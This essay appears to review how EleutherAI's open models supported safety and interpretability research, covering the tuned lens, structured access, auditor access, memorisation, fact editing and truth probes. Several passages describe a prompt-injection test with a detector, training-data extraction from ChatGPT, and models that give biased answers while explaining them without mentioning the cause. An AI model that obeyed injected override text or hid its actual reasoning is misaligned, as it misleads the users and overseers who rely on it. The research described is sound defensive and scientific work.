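The team tested the tuned lens on public models with up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM, OPT and Pythia. At intermediate layers, it predicted the actual next token much better than the logit lens and was less biased towards particular tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens's average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differ by less than 0.01 bits.

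A lens could still pick up patterns that don't affect the model's output. To check this, Belrose and colleagues erased the features that mattered most to the lens from the hidden state, one at a time, and measured how much the model's own output changed. In the layer they highlighted, from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the effects on the lens and on the model had a correlation of 0.89, and no feature had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

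The most useful result for EleutherAI's argument came from prompts that contained wrong examples. Another team had used the logit lens to show that such examples can affect a model's early layers less than its last layer, but could not apply the method to GPT-Neo or BLOOM. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in two GPT-Neo models and a small BLOOM model. An intermediate layer gave better answers than the last layer, whose accuracy had fallen to chance. A user of an API would have seen only the last layer's answers and could not have known that an earlier layer gave better ones.

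The team's work on prompt injection is weaker evidence. They ran a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. A detector that followed the tuned lens's predictions from layer to layer caught the attacks almost perfectly on five tasks, but did only a little better than guessing on a set of science questions. A simpler method, which used the hidden state from one middle layer, did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks. Both methods required access to the model's internals, but every attack followed the same wording, so an ordinary text filter could probably have caught them too.

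Belrose and colleagues also used 143 checkpoints of the same model and found that questions whose answers took longer to settle during training tended to need more layers before the model's prediction settled. They needed the checkpoints from training as well as the final weights.

### Structured access

Researchers could do everything the tuned lens requires on the model owner's computers. Shevlane proposed this kind of arrangement as part of structured access, which he says also means preventing users from copying the model or altering it without permission. One of his examples was GPT-3's API, which let OpenAI monitor how people used the model, block those who broke the rules and change the rules later. OpenAI could not have done this after publishing the weights.

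Shevlane hoped that such services could recover some of the benefits of open models. A researcher could upload a program that automates an interpretability analysis, and the owner would run it on the model and send back the results. The logit lens would suit this scheme well, since the program could return a short table of predicted tokens. Alternatively, owners could give deeper access to approved researchers who agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, the AI governance research centre GovAI suggested special logins for researchers and access to versions of a model from different stages of training. It remained unclear how much detail an owner could safely return.

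One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replied that open release gives each user the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. Shevlane also suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and require companies to let outsiders run interpretability tests. That is a reasonable answer on who should govern the technology, but it offered little to a researcher in 2022 because nobody had yet made those rules.

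### Researcher programmes

The programmes that companies did set up mainly made existing services cheaper. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection let researchers apply for subsidised use of their APIs. Reviewing applications took about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI. OpenAI also gave $1.25 million in credits to a US government programme for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic gave the programme credits too, but not for research on model safety.

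Many of the developers' APIs allowed fine-tuning, but researchers often couldn't reach the base models (the versions before developers trained them to behave as assistants) or study the safety filters separately. Researchers had no access to the models' deeper internals, and the leading developers did not share their training data. The companies also chose whom to admit, so they could favour research that fitted their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

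Researchers who tested a model's safeguards risked losing their accounts, because their prompts looked like an attacker's. Midjourney closed several paid accounts of researchers testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Such suspensions seem to have been fairly rare, but few companies had an adequate appeals process.

### Experiments on hosted models

A public project has come closer to Shevlane's proposal. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a service that runs researchers' experiments inside large models. A researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer with a tool called nnsight, which records the steps and sends them to NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric. NDIF keeps models loaded on its own GPUs, inserts the recorded steps into the model's computation, and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep.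 Several people can share one copy of a model, which spreads the cost.

In one demonstration, a researcher raises the values of three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can also collect gradients and alter weights through the service, so it provides most of the levels of access that a text API lacks.

The service runs models whose weights are already public, so it solves the problem of cost but doesn't give researchers access to models whose weights are secret. Cost is a serious problem because many researchers can't run a large model even when its weights are public. Loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, far more than most university groups can afford. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers, they found that most of those published since February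 2023 still studied weak models, even though much better ones were public.

NDIF also shows that the technical part of Shevlane's idea is feasible. A company could run a similar service for a private model, but it would have to check that outsiders couldn't rebuild the model from the returned values.

### What outside auditors need and what they get

Auditors are outsiders whom a company, or sometimes a government, brings in to check a model for danger. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read the replies, because no one can try every possible input. A model might misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare trigger, which an auditor may never send. Text tests can therefore prove that a model has a fault, but they are poor evidence that it has none. Activations and gradients give auditors other ways to search for faults, and documents about training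 help them decide where to look.

Some of the authors worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies, so they had a professional interest in deeper access. They concede that interpretability methods are imperfect and that scaling up a thorough analysis is an unsolved problem. Their case is strongest for access to gradients and fine-tuning, which have already exposed failures that ordinary prompting missed.

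Casper and colleagues describe ways for companies to give auditors access without handing over a model's weights. One is "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. But Casper and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it.

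By January 2026, companies had made only modest progress. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often had only text access, and days rather than weeks to work. Testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week each. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The code also asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term, and Charnock and colleagues think text access with minimal information would meet the code's lowest standard.

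According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators "rarely — if ever" see a model's internals, its training data or its chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Charnock and colleagues report that some recent evaluations did include the chain of thought and allowed more time. Neither source describes routine access of the kind the tuned lens needs. Companies had agreed to work with these evaluators, so an unknown researcher could expect less access.

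### Necessary access and optional publication

Part of EleutherAI's claim is true by definition. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights and activations, which a text API can't supply. Research that edits weights or follows a model through training also needs more than a text API. Researchers can run bias tests, behavioural evaluations and prompting studies through an API, so this part of the claim doesn't cover them.

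Researchers who need access to a model's weights don't necessarily need their own copy. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, de facto white-box access permits everything that full possession of a model does, except copying the weights. In principle, OpenAI could have let outsiders run the logit lens on GPT-3 without publishing the model's weights. Whether public weights were necessary therefore depends on what access the owners offered, and they offered little enough to make EleutherAI's case much stronger. OpenAI's API didn't give outsiders access to GPT-3's hidden states, and five years after EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, companies were still withholding such access from most evaluators.

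EleutherAI could also have kept its weights private and run other people's experiments for them. Shevlane acknowledged that the infrastructure for this might be too much for developers with few resources, and EleutherAI had trained its models on borrowed hardware. Publishing the weights cost far less than running such a service, and researchers could start work without asking permission.

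## What did safety researchers learn from GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX?

In their paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues cited seven works that earlier public models had "explicitly enabled". Only two of the seven relied heavily on EleutherAI's models, so the list is weaker evidence for the group's own releases than it looks.

### The seven cited works

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how much GPT-Neo and GPT-J had memorised from the Pile. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested several families of models, one of them made up of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, on questions that people often get wrong.

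Two other works started from GPT-2. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how a model recalls facts, mainly using the largest GPT-2. They used GPT-J to check that their editing method worked on a bigger model. The blogger who invented the logit lens described it in *interpreting GPT* in 2020, before GPT-Neo existed, and in May 2021 added a notebook that tried it on other models, including GPT-Neo.

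The remaining three works did not use EleutherAI's weights. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) used five models from other groups, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Two came from an earlier team that had studied the removal of repeated text from training data. Black and colleagues complain elsewhere in their paper that no team reporting gains from removing repeated text had released its trained models, so by their account Kandpal and colleagues did not get those two from a public release.

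In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts a document if that document was in its training data. They trained their own models because this can't be measured with a single finished one. They trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, gave each model a different random quarter of the documents, and compared the models that had seen a document with those that hadn't. The only outside model output they used was 24,576 published texts from Grover, a model that writes news articles.

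In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million captioned images, rather than a language model. They found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs, and innocuous searches returned pornographic images. Of the 34,516 entries whose captions contained the word "Desi", 34% also contained a term from a short list of mostly sexual words. LAION-400M's makers had filtered it with CLIP, a public OpenAI model that matches images to text. Birhane and colleagues mention EleutherAI only as an earlier success of the movement to build open versions of closed systems, to which LAION-400M also belongs.

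Black and colleagues wrote of "previous models", which includes GPT-2 and other groups' releases as well as their own. In that sense, their claim is fair for five of the seven works, though only partly for Kandpal and colleagues'. It is wrong for Zhang and colleagues' work and applies to Birhane and colleagues' only loosely, through CLIP. Two groups on the list had made EleutherAI's models central to a study within a year of GPT-Neo's release.

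### Memorised training data

A language model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them, including phone numbers and other personal details. Before 2022, researchers knew this happened but had only a very loose idea of how often. In an earlier study of GPT-2, Carlini and others prompted the model, checked the output by hand and found about 600 memorised passages, or 0.00000015% of its training data.

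Carlini and colleagues could do much better with the Pile because they knew exactly what the models had been trained on. They took a passage from the Pile, gave the model its beginning, and checked whether the model produced the next 50 tokens word for word when it always chose the most likely token. If it did, they called the passage extractable. Fifty tokens is about 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence, so a chance match is unlikely unless the text is very predictable.

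They ran the test on four models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-J. Their main sample had about 500,000 passages and deliberately favoured text that appears many times in the Pile. The results from this sample therefore show how memorisation changes, and overstate how common it is. They found three patterns:

- Larger models memorised more. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model could reproduce.
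- Models were much more likely to reproduce passages that occurred many times in the training data.
- Longer prompts uncovered more. GPT-J completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens, and 65% after 450 tokens.

To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing how a text continues, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web pages. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. GPT-Neo must therefore have memorized most of what it reproduced.

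A second sample, drawn evenly from the whole Pile, gave a better idea of how much text the models had memorised. Given very long prompts, GPT-J completed 7% of these passages and the largest GPT-2 completed 2%. From such comparisons, the team estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

The study could not have been done without the public training data. It also required models of several sizes trained on that data, which EleutherAI had published. The test uses only prompts and replies, not the models' internals, so an API would have been enough if its owner had also published the training text. Having the weights mainly made it practical to run about a million generations.

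Training data made a large difference when Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on Meta's OPT models, which were trained on a cleaned-up collection that only partly overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Without the original data, they wrote, they couldn't tell whether Meta's removal of repeated text had prevented memorisation or the models had memorised other text.

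EleutherAI had not removed repeated passages from the Pile, partly because it could not afford large comparisons and saw no effect in small ones. This made its models useful for studying memorisation but bad for privacy. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model generated a passage about 1,000 times as often when the passage appeared ten times in the training data as when it appeared once. A model trained without repeated text emitted about a twentieth as much of its training data. They also found that doubling a small model's passes over the data roughly tripled how often it repeated training text. GPT-NeoX-20B made a second, partial pass over the Pile, which, along with its larger size, may have made it memorise more than GPT-J. Carlini and colleagues did not include GPT-NeoX-20B because its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, differed from the one the smaller models used.

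The test overstates what an attacker could do, because an attacker rarely has the exact words that precede a secret. It also misses some memorised text. Among passages that occurred 100 times, 16% of the model's completions matched the expected ending, but 33% appeared somewhere in the Pile. Zhang and colleagues raised the more basic problem that counting copies mostly picks up common text such as licences and templates. In their experiments, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores for counterfactual memorisation, the kind that depends on one particular document being in the training data. That kind matters more for private information, and GPT-J's release did not make it easier to measure.

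Research on memorisation has continued. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training text from open models, including GPT-Neo, without prompting them with the start of that text. They then extracted training text from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat one word forever. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested newer models but still used EleutherAI's data, specifically Books3, the Pile's collection of pirated books. They found that most models had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

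The 2022 study came entirely from researchers at Google Research, which complicates EleutherAI's claim that its releases would mainly help people outside the leading companies. Google could train models far larger than GPT-J, but the researchers still gained something from EleutherAI, because anyone could check results obtained on public models and public data.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

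The Pile also let researchers test whether a model that answers sums correctly has learned to calculate. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared how often numbers occur in the Pile with the accuracy of GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and then asked it for sums, products or conversions between units of time. A model that had learned the general method should have been about equally accurate on common and rare numbers.

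GPT-J could correctly multiply 24 by 18 but failed on 23 by 18, and 24 appears more often than 23 in the Pile, the model's training data. On some tasks, the models' accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers was more than 70 percentage points higher than on the rarest tenth.

Accuracy was correlated with how often numbers appeared in the training data, but common numbers may be easier for other reasons. Round numbers, for example, are both frequent in text and easy to multiply. Showing that frequency itself was responsible would have required training new models on altered data. The results do show that an average score on an arithmetic test can hide a large difference between familiar and unfamiliar problems. This matters for safety testing because a developer may overestimate how reliably a model will handle cases that its training data rarely covered.

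For this experiment, the researchers needed the Pile, the models' training text, far more than the weights, since they judged the models by their answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment on GPT-3, because they lacked its training text.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used GPT-J's weights to study how it adds, and also examined a Pythia model and a Llama model. They found that the models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, like hands on clocks that turn at different speeds, and add two numbers by combining the positions. When they changed these representations, the models' answers changed accordingly. GPT-J therefore has a general method for addition, at least for the small numbers the researchers studied, even though its accuracy in earlier tests varied with the frequency of the numbers.

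### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a model retrieve a fact. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's hidden state separately. When GPT-2 completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", many of these parts are active, so seeing which ones are active doesn't show which ones matter.

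Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject and then repairs one piece at a time. It has three steps:

1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt and record every hidden state. They also note the probability P that the model gives to the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer processes them. The probability of "Seattle" falls to a lower value, P*.
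3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but replace one hidden state, for one token at one layer, with its value from the clean run. They let the model finish and measure the new probability, P_r.

They calculate two quantities from these probabilities:

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect = P_r − P*

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 80% in the clean run, 10% after the noise and 40% after the researchers restore one state. The total effect is 70 percentage points, and that state's indirect effect is 30. A state with a large indirect effect carries much of the information the model needs to give the right answer. The researchers repeat the restoration for every token and layer to map the important states.

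Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2. As they expected, states near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, had a strong effect. They were surprised to find a second group of important states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring one of these states, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

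The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the position where the model must answer.

### Editing facts

To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues changed a fact by altering the weights in one MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix W as a table that returns a value when given a key. The key k is a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and the value v is a list that makes the model give the new answer. They estimate k by running the model on the subject's name after 50 random pieces of text, and find v by a search that leaves the weights unchanged. They then replace W with:

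W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives v, because the added part contributes exactly v − Wk. The researchers estimated the matrix C from Wikipedia text to summarise the keys that the MLP usually receives. C directs the change away from those keys, so the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the test barely distinguished the two methods. Meng and colleagues gave more weight to a harder set of false statements, such as one that placed the Space Needle in Paris. They reported that ROME's edits carried over to reworded questions without changing unrelated facts, while earlier methods achieved only one or the other.

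Their follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), made more use of EleutherAI's models. Meng and a slightly different team spread the changes over several layers and inserted 10,000 facts at once into GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. This is among the clearest cases of outside researchers using GPT-NeoX-20B for something they couldn't have done through an API. Causal tracing and editing require access to a model's internals, but not to its training data. Meng and colleagues developed the techniques on GPT-2, so EleutherAI mainly contributed larger models to test them on.

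The main criticism of the work also came from an experiment on GPT-J. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the layers it identifies should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by editing GPT-J at different layers and comparing the results with the tracing scores. The scores were almost no help in predicting which layer would work best, and edits often succeeded in layers with low scores.

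A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues had partly anticipated this, since they conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. But they had originally used the location of a fact to predict where an edit would succeed, and Hase and colleagues showed that this inference doesn't hold. Causal tracing may still show which states carry information about the subject, but it doesn't show where to edit the model.

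Researchers also found that edits did more damage than the early tests had detected. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made long series of edits to GPT-2 and GPT-J. The models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then failed abruptly. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used a toy model to study why this happens, and found that an edit could distort what the model had learned about things the editor didn't mean to change. Causal tracing gave higher scores to the first of the model's two MLPs, as the earlier work suggested, and the researchers made their edits there. That agreement is weak evidence for a claim about the middle layers of a large model, because the toy model had only two layers.

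By 2025 the doubts extended to how researchers had scored their edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) noted that common tests fed the model parts of the correct answer while it was replying. When Yang and colleagues tested edited models in conditions closer to normal use, the success rate fell from about 96% to under 40%.

Editing might one day let developers correct errors or remove dangerous knowledge, although someone could also use it to plant falsehoods. So far the research has produced a useful way to study models and several warnings about drawing conclusions from that method. GPT-J was important to both the original claims and the warnings, because critics could run their experiments on the same model.

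### Truthfulness and model size

Lin and colleagues tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, which many people wrongly believe causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people.

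Larger models were usually less truthful. GPT-J was 17% less truthful than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, about a fiftieth of its size. Lin and colleagues explained that a better model of human writing also learns common misconceptions. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better, as larger models usually do.

Part of the effect came from how the researchers made the test. They tried out questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded many that it reliably answered correctly, so the remaining questions were harder for that model in particular. EleutherAI's models were a useful check because they showed the same trend, even though nobody had selected the questions to fool them. The scoring also favoured small models, which often gave vague or irrelevant answers, because an answer that said nothing false counted as truthful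 even if it was useless.

The researchers judged what the models wrote and could test GPT-3 through its API, so the weights were not essential for this study. EleutherAI contributed a second family of similar models at several sizes. The researchers didn't need the Pile either, although others could use it to check whether a particular misconception was common in the training text.

Lin and colleagues had suggested that changing how developers train models would make them more truthful, but that scaling up alone would not. OpenAI soon reported gains in truthfulness after training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues' test, TruthfulQA, became one of the most widely used measures of truthfulness. In January 2025, Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option on about 80% of its multiple-choice questions from the answer options alone. Evans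 and others published a corrected version with two options per question. A high score on the old version is weak evidence that a model is truthful.

### Finding truth without labels

A model may write something that it internally represents as false, for example when its prompt contains errors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to find out what a model represents as true without relying on its answers or on examples labeled by people. Such a method would be most useful for questions that are too hard for people to check. GPT-J was the only GPT-3-style model among the six they tested.

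Their method starts from a yes-or-no question. The researchers write it out twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no", and record the model's activations for both versions. They adjust the activations so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting which word came at the end. They then train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no", by minimising:

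loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second is small when either probability is close to zero. Without it, the probe could minimize the first term by always answering 50%. Neither term uses the correct answer. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25, for a total of 0.25.

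Across ten sets of questions, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led a model to answer wrongly. Because the formula treats "true" and "false" symmetrically, a researcher who has found the direction in the activations still has to work out which end of it corresponds to "true".

Many features other than truth can also satisfy the formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe could achieve a low loss by tracking any feature that differs between the two versions of the question. They then tested this in experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of the text, the probe often learned to detect which word it was. When they added a fictional character's opinion, the probe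 could learn to track that opinion. A probe that tracks what some person believes would be misleading in exactly the cases where Burns and colleagues wanted to use it.

The study required access to the model's activations, which an ordinary API would not have provided. It didn't need the training data, and GPT-J was one of several usable models. Follow-up work has moved to stronger models and often gone back to labelled examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-J, to tell honest replies from deceptive ones.

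### The work of EleutherAI's members

Researchers outside EleutherAI, at universities such as MIT, Oxford and Berkeley or companies such as Google, did all the studies on memorisation, arithmetic, facts, truthfulness and truth directions. EleutherAI members' main contribution to interpretability was the tuned lens. The blogger who had invented the logit lens began the project with two others early in 2022. It stalled when one of them started a company and the others were busy, and Nora Belrose later revived it. The logit lens is still used as a reference point, and posts about auditing models and interpreting their reasoning were still linking to the original post, *interpreting GPT*, in 2026.

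The group also learned how much the format of a test can change a language model's score. On a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, evaluators usually check whether a model gives the highest probability to the letter of the right option. When EleutherAI scored the full text of each option instead, accuracy rose by about as much as it would from replacing a model of 6.7 billion parameters with one of 175 billion. An evaluator looking for dangerous knowledge could therefore badly underestimate a model because of a small choice of format.

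Black and colleagues found a similar problem with worked examples. Other researchers had tested GPT-3 and concluded that examples in the prompt didn't help on that set of questions. But GPT-NeoX-20B and Meta's FairSeq models improved when given five examples, so the conclusion had depended on testing a single family of models. Black and colleagues could make this comparison because more than one organisation had released weights, though access to the models' text output would have been enough.

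EleutherAI was slow to produce the alignment work it had hoped to do. Leahy left to found Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, and Leo Gao and Ben Wang joined OpenAI. Other members moved to Stability AI, which makes an image generator, or to their own projects. By its own account, EleutherAI was then badly placed to do alignment research other than interpretability. It had trained people who went on to do safety work, but this benefit didn't depend on publishing the weights.

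EleutherAI's paper and download counts don't measure how much safety research came from GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The group now counts more than 200 papers, but these are its own research on many subjects. Its count of over 100 million model downloads includes Pythia and doesn't show how people used the models.

### The five alignment directions

Black and colleagues proposed five directions for alignment research, and the one researchers pursued most on these models was mechanistic interpretability. It includes causal tracing, the tuned lens and the study of how GPT-J does addition. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which also used GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, found that when a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, a few attention components carry a compact signal for the task. Adding that signal to an unrelated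 prompt could make the model perform the task there. Nobody has yet used these models to catch a deceptive process before it caused harm, which was Black and colleagues' ultimate goal.

The proposal to use language models as reward models succeeded mostly outside EleutherAI. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a reward model built from GPT-3 and published the results in early 2022, and Anthropic did similar work on private models. CarperAI, which grew out of EleutherAI, set out to make the method available to everyone. It released a software library, trlX, and a worked example that trained GPT-J to summarise text. This work spread the technique but did not settle whether a model's knowledge of human writing makes its scores harder to game, the question Black and colleagues had raised.

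Written reasoning also developed mainly on larger, private models. Google researchers found in early 2022 that asking a model to reason in steps before answering began to help only at around 100 billion parameters, five times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. The warning that such reasoning might not match how a model decides was well founded, and Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) needed only an API to show this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They changed a feature of the prompt to push GPT-3.5 and Claude towards a particular answer. The models gave that answer and explained it without mentioning the change.

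GPT-J did help researchers make models reason better. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had it write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned it on them. After several rounds, it did about as well on a test of common sense as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. This was capabilities research, and it required access to the weights just as interpretability research does. It is an example of the risk that Black and colleagues had accepted, and it shows that a model well behind the frontier can still help people develop better training methods.

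Research on simulated agents produced more theory than measurement. *Simulators*, the best-known essay on the subject, which Conjecture's researchers published in 2022, argues that a model like GPT is better understood as something that can imitate many characters than as an agent with its own goals. The essay influenced how alignment researchers talk about language models, but it doesn't report the tests of power-seeking that Black and colleagues had suggested.

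People who wanted a model to help with alignment research needed the most capable one they could get, and that was never one of EleutherAI's. In 2023, OpenAI used the large, closed GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons in the small, open GPT-2 respond to, and then to check how well the explanations predicted the neurons' behaviour. EleutherAI's members later built an open version of this kind of automated interpretability, and they too could use newer models from other developers.

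## Did the research need large models?

EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX-20B partly because it believed that some properties worth studying for safety appear only in large models. If so, researchers outside the big companies would need larger public models every time the private ones grew. Later events give some reason to doubt that the research needed such large models. Nobody seriously asked for the partly trained checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B. By the end of 2022 the group had stopped trying to build ever larger models and released a set of smaller ones, which researchers began using within days.

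### EleutherAI's change of direction

EleutherAI hadn't planned enough storage for the checkpoints, so members had to move files off the disk by hand, and more than once they forgot and the run crashed.

The lack of requests for the checkpoints doesn't prove that researchers had no use for a large model, since some were working on the finished one. Anyone who wanted the checkpoints had to write to the group and then store a full copy of the model for each one. The checkpoints also covered only one model, so researchers could have watched an ability appear during training, but without a matching smaller model they couldn't have worked out whether size had anything to do with it.

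EleutherAI gave a different reason for changing course. It had started training large models because researchers needed hands-on access to technology like GPT-3, and in 2020 it had to build such models itself. By late 2022 other organisations were releasing models as large as GPT-3. EleutherAI announced that it was now free to do the research it had wanted the models for, on interpretability, alignment and learning dynamics (how a model changes as it trains).

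The group was also short of people. After releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, it went through a lull so long that members wondered whether the group was over. Stella Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning its revival, and EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023.

In a statement of its alignment plans, EleutherAI said it was well equipped to support interpretability research on larger models that resemble the ones companies sell. But the largest model in Pythia, the suite it built for this research, has 12 billion parameters, eight billion fewer than GPT-NeoX-20B.

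### Pythia

Within a week of Pythia's release in December 2022, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had contacted EleutherAI about it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Pythia* that they wanted a family of models with public weights and training data, a documented training history, and the same design at every size. No existing family had all of these. EleutherAI's own earlier models came fairly close, but the group had trained them on slightly different data, in different orders, and had saved checkpoints at inconsistent intervals. Meta's OPT family went up to 175 billion parameters, but some of its models had only two checkpoints.

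Pythia comes in eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate passages, which makes 16 models. Every model processed about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3, in 143,000 steps. The team saved each model before training began, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and after every 1,000th step, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model and nearly 2,500 in all.

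Within each of the two sets, every model saw the same text in the same order. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the exact text a model received at any step. Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They used one network design throughout, although other researchers had advised against that design for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. To their surprise, the Pythia models did about as well as OPT models of the same size.

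Consistency matters because it removes rival explanations. If GPT-NeoX-20B can do something that GPT-J can't, the cause could be its size, its different tokenizer or its second pass over part of the Pile. Two Pythia models from the same set differ in little except size. A researcher can also change the training text that follows a checkpoint and retrain the model from there to see the effect.

To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues retrained four of the models from a point 7% before the end of training, after replacing the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. On a test that pairs pronouns with occupations, every retrained model gave fewer stereotyped answers than its original version. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite, and the models lost very little of their general ability to predict text. Bias also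 fell on another test, but its results fluctuated during training, and the team couldn't tell whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

The team needed the training text, the checkpoints and the training code for this experiment, so a finished model of any size would not have been enough, even with public weights.

### Where size made a difference

Pythia also let researchers test the scale claim directly. Earlier work had shown that GPT-J does sums more accurately with numbers that appear often in the Pile. Biderman and colleagues asked at what model size and point in training this pattern begins. They tested the models on addition, multiplication and quiz questions, and counted how often each number or name appeared in the text each checkpoint had been trained on.

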